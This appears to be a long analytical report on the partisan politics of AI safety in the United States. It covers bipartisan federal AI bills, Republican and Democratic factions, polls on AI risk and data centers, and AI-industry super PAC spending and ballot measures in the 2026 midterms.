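In Utah, Republicans disagreed with one another. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and exposing them to lawsuits if they punish whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Trump's White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed.

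After the dispute, Fiefia ran against a sitting Republican senator in a June primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Republican voters in one Utah district may have chosen him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning. He plans to introduce the bill again, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

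### Who sponsors the federal bills

Most of the main federal AI safety proposals have sponsors from both parties. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main effect |
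|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Requires audits and incident reports, and allows the government to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Requires companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and allows the government to order it after certain incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Makes companies liable for hacking by AI agents |
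| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), John Hickenlooper (D), Todd Young (R), Blackburn (R) | Supports voluntary standards and testing, and gives CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, a basis in law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency is ready |

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is one of the House cosponsors of his proposal. Hawley has gone further than the table suggests. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. A year later the two senators were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol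 Hill*).

A list of sponsors can show that a bill has supporters in both parties, but not how many. Sponsors also look for a partner from the other party because having one makes the bill seem more likely to pass. Floor votes would be better evidence, but Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative, said in September that he had not seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

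Supporters of these bills may also be subsystem shopping, or steering the bills toward policy areas where they expect more support. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and Hawley and Murphy wrote their bill about hacking. Republicans already care about homeland security and hacking, and neither subject has much to do with racial bias.

### Factions inside the parties

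*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six camps. The "Tech Right" wants fast development and a federal law that overrides the states, while "MAGA Populists" distrust the technology companies. "AI Populists" mostly work through the Democratic Party and care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. The other three camps, "AI Safety", "AI Ethics" and "Pragmatists", don't fit neatly into either party.

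The Republican split was visible at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as traitors to the nation and the faith. He later confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, who had just compared technology company founders to the Founding Fathers. Another speaker suggested that conservatives work with labor unions, and Hawley attacked what he called a transhumanist revolution.

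Miller had been involved in the AI safety community for years, so his speech is weak evidence of what nationalists in general believe. Some of the anger was about chatbots with liberal opinions, and it might fade if companies sold conservative ones or if Trump asked his supporters to drop the subject. But Blackburn rejected a five-year ban on state AI laws that Trump supported, according to Cruz, and Fiefia promised to revive a bill that Trump's White House had helped stop.

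Democrats disagree over how far AI regulation should go and how closely to work with the industry. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that after the midterms, more than 50 advocacy groups asked the party's leaders not to let allies of big technology companies chair important committees. The National Law Review describes Democratic proposals ranging from federal technical standards to charters for AI companies, similar to those banks need.

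Not all progressives share the AI safety movement's fears, even when they support the same bill. Ocasio-Cortez has told her supporters that technology billionaires are a bigger threat to humanity than robots are. So her reason for wanting a pause is closer to Gebru's criticism of the industry than to the fear that AI will escape human control.

### The response to Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing toward AI that can improve itself. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials had responded to his post by calling for legislation. Most were Democrats, including Khanna, Murphy, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 17, 107 Democrats, about half of the party's House members, had asked the Republican speaker to cancel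 a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

That month, party was a better predictor of which lawmakers publicly demanded action on AI safety than of which were writing bills. Democrats had less to lose by speaking up because they were in the minority and Trump was dismissing the warnings, so demanding action embarrassed him without hurting them. Several of the first to respond may also run for president. Meanwhile, Hawley, a Republican, was asking for a vote on his own bill, and senators from both parties were preparing another, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

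### Plans for January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress opens. They plan to start with hearings, which need no Republican votes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill that would set minimum federal requirements for testing and audits.

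Top Democratic leaders have committed to less. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's nominee for speaker, has called for "decisive" action but has not settled on specific rules, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. He had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take work from their committees. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that there is no agreement on preemption either.

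Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all their senators vote for a bill, they still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A few populists like Hawley could therefore help Democrats get a bill through Congress, but overriding a veto would take many more Republicans.

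Lofgren, who is set to chair the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that politicization could make AI legislation harder to pass than bills on fusion or quantum computing (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). She still named AI as one of her priorities.

### The European Parliament

The European Parliament did not split into left and right when it voted on the AI Act, a comprehensive AI law, in March 2024. It approved the act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Greens, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the center-right European People's Party together held about 490 of the 705 seats, so some of the votes in favor must have come from members further to the right or left, or from those who belonged to no group. The 46 votes against were too few to be a majority of any of the three largest groups.

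As with the 99-1 vote, lawmakers had disagreed more than the final count suggests. In 2023 the European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions to a proposed ban on live facial recognition in public places. Police use of AI also divided American state legislators more than most other uses did.

European lawmakers also faced different incentives. No president's success or failure decides the next election, so they gain less by opposing a popular law. Companies had a reason to want a single European law, since the alternative was up to 27 national ones. In the United States, the same desire for a single law has made preemption of state laws the hardest part of the bargain.

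### Party or faction?

Party predicts better than faction whether a lawmaker wants binding AI regulation in general, and where they stand on discrimination and policing. It also predicts most Democrats' views on preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law, since even Democrats who accept a federal law usually want to keep stronger state rules. Faction matters more among Republicans, because those who side with Cruz want to override the states and those who side with Fiefia don't. It also matters more on a superintelligence ban, whose leading sponsors come from the Democratic left, and on making companies liable for what their AI agents do, which Hawley and several Democrats support.

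Support for research funding and voluntary testing seems to depend little on party or faction. The House Science Committee approved a set of bipartisan AI bills in July 2026, and a Senate committee approved an earlier version of the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024 without a recorded vote. But Jacobson and the Schiffs warn that agreement on mild measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", with Democrats seeing the measures as a first step toward stricter rules and Republicans seeing them as a way to avoid such rules. Lawmakers who agree to fund safety tests may later disagree over whether companies must pass them.

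## Do voters on the left and right disagree about AI risk?

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans worry about AI at similar rates, and most people in both parties want humans to stay in control of it. Democrats are more likely to say that AI is moving too fast and needs stricter regulation. The parties differ most over data centers, which have little to do with how an AI model behaves.

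### What the polls asked

One pollster in the table below, the AI Policy Institute, is an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation. The others do not campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute's figures come from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, and Quinnipiac University's come from WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. Pew Research Center published its figures in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and YouGov (2026) also published its own. The University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) figures come from an article by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, who ran the poll. AP-NORC is a joint project of the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago.

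Quotation marks show a pollster's own words, and a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Pollster, date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer mandatory safety measures and government approval of advanced models to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, January 2025, 1,228 people | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Prefer a ban on developing more powerful AI to no regulation | Same poll | 47% | 48% | −1 |
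| Congress should authorize the US AI Safety Institute | Same poll | 63% | 48% | 15 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass, April 2025, national sample | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| The government should strictly regulate AI | Same poll | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| "The increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited | Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
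| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026, adults | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, September 2026, adults | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose an AI data center in their community | Quinnipiac, September 2026, registered voters | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| AI needs stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, national sample | 80% | 61% | 19 |

In eight of the ten rows, at least half of each party gave the same answer. The exceptions are the ban, which slightly under half of each party preferred to no regulation, and the AI Safety Institute. Many people in both parties were unsure about the institute, so the 15-point gap does not mean that most Republicans opposed it.

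Democrats and Republicans are closest on general worry about AI and on keeping it under human control. Eight in ten people told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

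In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Majorities of both parties did so despite the mention of China, though Democrats and liberals favored it more.

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about regulating AI than about regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by a progressive advocacy group, found that 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. When asked about business in general, 65% of Democrats worried more about too little regulation, while 61% of Republicans worried more about too much. So as of November 2025, many Republicans who distrusted regulation in general seem to have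 made an exception for AI.

Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between the parties in their poll, but they say the parties are "of one mind" on AI regulation because party had no significant effect once they accounted for age, race, income, education, gender and ideology. That conclusion is too strong, because accounting for ideology removes much of the left-right difference that the question is about.

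### Why the table does not show a trend

The size of the partisan gap depends partly on the question. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of 0, −1 and 15 points within the same three days by asking different questions. The table's increase from no gap in January 2025 to 19 points in October 2026 may therefore reflect differences between questions rather than growing partisanship. In the institute's question on safety mandates, the only alternative was regulating only users, so a Republican who wanted light rules for developers had to choose between strict rules and none. The same person could answer no to a question about stricter regulation.

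Polls also differ in whom they count as a Republican or Democrat. Pew includes independents who lean toward a party, and some pollsters do not. For example, if 80% of 300 Democrats and 50% of 300 Republicans want stricter rules, the gap is 30 points. If each party also has 200 leaners, 60% of whom want stricter rules, including them changes the figures to 72% and 54% and narrows the gap to 18 points. Some of the polls also cover all adults, while others cover only registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely.

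In both polls, about 65% of people said AI was moving too fast, but the partisan gap was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 in AP-NORC's, taken a few months later. Republicans may have changed their minds, since Trump spent September dismissing warnings from AI company leaders. But the gaps may also differ because YouGov's respondents seem to have been freer to say they were unsure. About 12% of them chose none of the three answers about pace, compared with about 1% in AP-NORC's poll. To show whether opinion changed, the same pollster would have to ask the same question again.

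Wording matters even more for the most extreme risks. In a YouGov poll, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, a claim YouGov adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the UMass poll, 56% thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These answers can all be consistent, because someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone has good reason to be concerned but would disagree with Yudkowsky's claim.

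### Data centers

Quinnipiac's 30-point gap on local data centers is unusually large. YouGov's was 12 points (64% to 52%). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a 15-point gap (69% to 54%) in a survey of 1,320 people in June and July. In a July Politico/Public First poll, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their homes, compared with 33% of Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In the other three polls, most Republicans opposed a local data center.

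People oppose data centers mostly for local reasons. Quinnipiac's analyst mentioned the environment, noise and energy use. Opposition also changes separately from views on AI policy. When Annenberg asked the same questions twice in 2026, four months apart, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while views on regulating AI hardly changed.

Changing the question can also narrow the partisan gap. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would bar a local data center that came with no rules on AI. With AI guardrails attached, 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept it, so Democrats were still more reluctant, but by 5 points instead of 15. This is weak evidence of how people would react to an actual project, because the institute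 wants such guardrails and few real disputes over building permits offer that choice.

### When Republicans were the more worried party

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Concern was about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2021, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pew has also asked twice about confidence in the government and in American companies.

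| Answer | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 31% | about 45% | about −15 |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
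| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

Overall public concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2025 because the parties moved in opposite directions, with Democrats becoming 5 points more concerned and Republicans 9 points less. The near-perfect agreement in June 2025 may therefore have been a point where two trends crossed rather than a stable consensus. When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The report breaks this result down by age but not by party, so it doesn't show whether Democrats are now clearly the more worried party.

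Age may explain part of the change. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 and 59% of those aged 50 to 64 were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, the figures were 55% and 47%. The younger group leans Democratic and the older group leans somewhat Republican, so the gap between the parties would shift even if each age group's views had changed for reasons unrelated to politics.

Answers to the questions about confidence reflect party politics more directly. The gap between the parties moved by 29 points between 2024, when Biden was president, and 2026, when Trump was. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Democrats still had faith in regulation, but many doubted that Trump's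 government would do it well.

A partisan gap has also appeared in confidence in companies, which should depend less on who is president. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, shows the same pattern. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones in 2026, with Republicans more favorable. In Fox's polls, which are broadly consistent with this, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points overall and by 13 among liberals from late 2023 to December 2025. Democrats may be judging the companies partly by their ties to Trump, but none of these polls included a question about people's reasons.

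These polls all predate the November 2026 election, and no pollster seems to have repeated the questions by party since. Democrats won control of Congress but not of the agencies that would enforce AI rules, so Democratic voters' confidence in the government could rise or fall.

### Does party affect how people use AI?

Differences between Democrats and Republicans can come from education or occupation rather than politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied AI use at work with data from Gallup's panel of workers. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they compared people with the same level of education. Among people who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more.

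For example, suppose 40% of office workers and 10% of manual workers use AI often, whichever party they support. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans work in offices, and the rest do manual work, then 31% of Democrats and 26.5% of Republicans will use AI often. The parties differ by 4.5 points only because a larger share of Democrats work in offices.

Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans saw a similar risk of losing their jobs to AI. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened, and it remained when Bloom and Makridis compared workers with similar jobs and education. They suggest that the two parties' beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge faster than their circumstances. One new gap of that size is not much evidence, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

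Around the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a much larger gap in worry. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. People can worry about a layoff they think is unlikely, so these figures don't show how many expect one. The 18-point difference may also partly reflect differences in the kinds of jobs Democrats and Republicans have, which Annenberg's published figures don't adjust for.

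### Which party do voters trust on AI?

A party owns an issue when voters widely trust it more than the other party on that issue. Polls in 2026 disagreed about which party was ahead on AI, largely because they gave respondents different answer choices. The NBC News figures below come from Particle.news' *NBC Poll*, and the Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

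| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | Almost none |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

When polls let people answer that neither party was better at handling AI, that was the most popular answer. In the Fox poll of 1,001 people, almost everyone picked a party and Democrats had a small lead, but the margin of error on that lead is about 6 points. In AP-NORC's poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling AI, and about three in ten chose neither.

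The 13-point Democratic lead on AI in Quinnipiac's poll may show only that Democrats were popular that month, not that voters see AI as a Democratic issue. Democrats led on all seven issues in the poll, and the same voters preferred a Democratic House by 12 points. AI also had the highest share of people with no opinion, at 16%, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues.

Two more September polls differed on which party voters prefer on AI, which suggests that neither has a secure lead. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll and describes AI as the party's only bright spot in it. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, although Rasmussen's polls often look better for Republicans than other firms' do.

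Voters had clearer opinions about Trump himself. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But most people did not trust the Democrats instead.

### Surveys outside the United States

Many people in other countries are uneasy about AI too. In a Pew survey of several countries, cited by Tech Brew, an average of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. These averages don't show whether left and right differ within each country.

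*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used 14,239 survey observations to estimate how strongly various beliefs predict people's views on AI regulation. In one model, the estimate was 0.63 for seeing AI as a high risk, 0.09 for being on the left and −0.04 for being on the right. In a second model, the estimates were 0.53, 0.17 and 0.06. In both, perceived risk clearly predicted views on regulation, being on the left predicted them weakly at most, and being on the right did not clearly predict them.

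Ideology may still matter, because the models compare people who see the same amount of risk in AI. If people on the left support regulation because they think AI is more dangerous, that appears in the models as an effect of perceived risk, not of ideology. Testing this would require comparing how dangerous people on the left and right think AI is in each country, and good European data on that are hard to find. The German survey described earlier compared what party supporters wanted from an AI service, not how dangerous they thought AI was.

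### No question about alignment research

None of these polls asked about alignment research. The closest question was AP-NORC's on human control of AI, which had broad support in both parties. But supporting human control doesn't necessarily mean supporting public funding for research on making AI reliable, since someone could think the way to keep control is to ban powerful AI or switch it off when it misbehaves.

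Many people who worry about AI may be more concerned about people misusing it than about alignment. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's September poll that Americans fear people using AI to harm others much more than they fear AI itself threatening humans. Research on making models follow instructions would not necessarily prevent such misuse.

The question about authorizing the AI Safety Institute comes closest to covering an institution that supports technical safety work. It showed a 15-point gap between the parties, but the Biden administration had created the institute, and the poll began the day before Trump took office. Republicans might have answered differently if the question had described the research without naming the institute. Many people in both parties had no opinion even on an existing institution, so more would probably be unsure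 about alignment research.

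## Did the 2026 midterms make AI safety a Democratic issue?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, after a campaign in which they attacked data centers far more often than Republicans did. The campaign linked opposition to data centers with the Democratic Party but did much less to link AI safety with either party, partly because the largest group spending to support stricter AI regulation backed candidates from both.

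### The groups and their money

Groups formed to influence AI policy worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Gage lists gifts to it of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen, from his business partner Ben Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans.

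Public First, which wants binding safety rules, also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its donations for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

Two smaller groups tried to make AI a campaign issue. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, attacked candidates of both parties. Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, attacked Republicans. But advertisements from Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Many voters who saw those advertisements would not have learned that AI had anything to do with the race.

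Published totals for the AI groups' spending differ widely because they cover different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives one of the middle figures. The largest is the sum of two figures in NDTV Profit (2026).

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
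| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by all AI-focused super PACs, from federal records up to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $117 million | More than $63 million by Public First, on its own count, and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |

The two middle totals leave out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting the Republican Byron Donalds. They may differ from each other because the trackers include different groups. Public First's own figure may cover costs besides advertising.

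Even the largest total is small beside the $445 million Elon Musk spent on the election. Leading the Future supported both parties, but according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), its donors Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Voters who judged the industry by its richest donors had good reason to think it sided with Republicans.

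### Counting winners

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Two races were undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future did better mostly because it chose safer seats. A group that backs 40 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, should expect 38 victories even if its money changes no votes. All of the network's candidates lost in the three competitive general-election races that Gage identifies.

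Public First's results are more informative because the candidates it backed in both parties supported some AI regulation. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. But the group's advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so many voters probably didn't know that these Republicans differed from others on AI. Their defeats therefore don't show that voters reject Republicans who support AI safety.

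In Florida's 25th District, each network backed the party one might expect the other to back. Leading the Future had supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in his primary, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won.

Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates in the general election and Tomorrow Together targeted six, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists. All ten lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

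### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second. On its own, this result suggests that the AI industry can defeat a politician who regulates it.

But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were choosing between two supporters of it. Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, according to an article republished by the advocacy group Encode AI. Unlike Bores, Lasher wants a moratorium on data centers.

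The attacks may also have helped Bores. Encode AI's general counsel says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Public First's $15 million could also explain much of that rise. The industry's network also lost some support because of the race. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and in October Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group.

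Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina suggests that the industry's support could not protect its allies and may even have harmed them. Graham was a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to press counts. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline."

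The money came in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble, so it probably did not cause her problems. She might have lost even without the AI industry's involvement, since other Republicans lost in places where their party had long been safe. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

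Bores's race was between candidates from the same party who both wanted safer AI. The South Carolina race did set the parties against each other, but over data centers, living costs and loyalty to Trump.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored new limits or requirements in 40, according to the final results in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of certain industrial projects.

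Some other totals cover a different period or count communities instead of measures. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) covers the whole year and reports that 46 of 47 decided measures favored greater limits. In Ohio, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts 18 communities, while Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts 21 measures. Both can be right, because voters in Wilmington, one of the 18 communities, decided four separate zoning changes. Trackers also seem to differ on what qualifies, since Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 successful restrictions in November alone.

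Some measures were much stricter than others. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved one. Elsewhere, limits applied only to projects using more than 25 megawatts, or lasted only 180 days.

About half the ballot measures on data centers were in Ohio, which Trump carried in three presidential elections, so many Republicans must have voted for limits. But opponents often had to organize to get a measure on the ballot, so these communities were probably more hostile to data centers than average. None of the measures was about how an AI model behaves.

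### Why exit polls cannot isolate the effect of AI

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC News's exit poll said AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress, with 23% calling them crucial and 33% a major factor. Because the question combined AI with data centers, a voter who feared losing a job to AI and one who disliked the noise of a nearby data center could give the same answer.

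Voters may also call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. Suppose 50 of 100 voters decide in spring to vote Democratic because prices are high. In October they see an advertisement that blames data centers for high electricity bills, and after voting, 30 of them call data centers a major factor. The issue would look decisive in an exit poll even though it changed no votes. Gabriel Lenz's research on how voters adopt their candidates' positions gives reason to expect this.

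The results are hard to interpret because nearly all Republicans faced the same national swing. If Republicans who supported data centers lost 7 points and otherwise similar Republicans lost 6, that support could explain only 1 of the 7 points. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost (87%) had records favorable to AI. But if 87% of all House Republicans had such records, those who had them were no more likely to be among the 15 than those who didn't.

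The best evidence that the issue changed votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centers were more likely to say they would vote Democratic than other people with the same party, ideology and demographic background. But people who turned against Trump over inflation might then have turned against the data centers he promotes, which would produce the same result.

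Some people close to the industry argue that AI hardly mattered. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress, who points to a New York Times/Siena poll in which AI and data centers ranked 19th among voters' concerns. He also says that Democratic candidates for governor who supported data center bans did worse than those who did not. That comparison may be unfair, because two Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium ran in Texas and Georgia, where their party had not held the governorship for decades.

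If AI hardly mattered, the obvious alternative explanation for the result is Trump. CBS News (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum" on him, and in its exit poll, voters unhappy with the economy favored Democrats. In the AP Voter Poll, about six in ten voters under 30 and four in ten aged 45 or over said they voted partly to oppose him, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). These answers are also voters' own accounts of their reasons, so they have the same weakness as the answers about AI. The two explanations also overlap, since Trump was the most prominent supporter of data centers and Democrats criticized him over that support.

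### Did Democrats follow the votes?

Democrats embraced AI safety after it began to look like a way to win elections, which fits the idea that politicians take up an issue when it offers a route to power. In November 2025, Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Democrats had just won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, and that worries about AI had no "anchor in one party." Nazzaro and Frazin date the party's unity on data centers to about the same time, a year before the midterms. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025 and called for new guardrails in 2026.

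The parties' spending on data center advertisements diverged later. From January to August 2026, each side spent just over $20 million on advertisements mentioning data centers, according to KERA News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Democrats ran 127 different advertisements and Republicans 67, mostly with the same message about electricity bills and tax breaks. For the general election, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports $140 million from Democrats and $28 million from Republicans. The two counts overlap and may cover different races, but that does not easily explain the change from near equality to five to one.

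*The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, shows a similar imbalance. It counts 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones with advertisements on what it calls "tech accountability." The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so this many would not have chosen the same theme unless it worked. That is reasonable evidence that Democrats expected the theme to win them votes, but not that it did. The group also wants Democrats to keep campaigning against technology companies, which gives it a reason to say the message worked.

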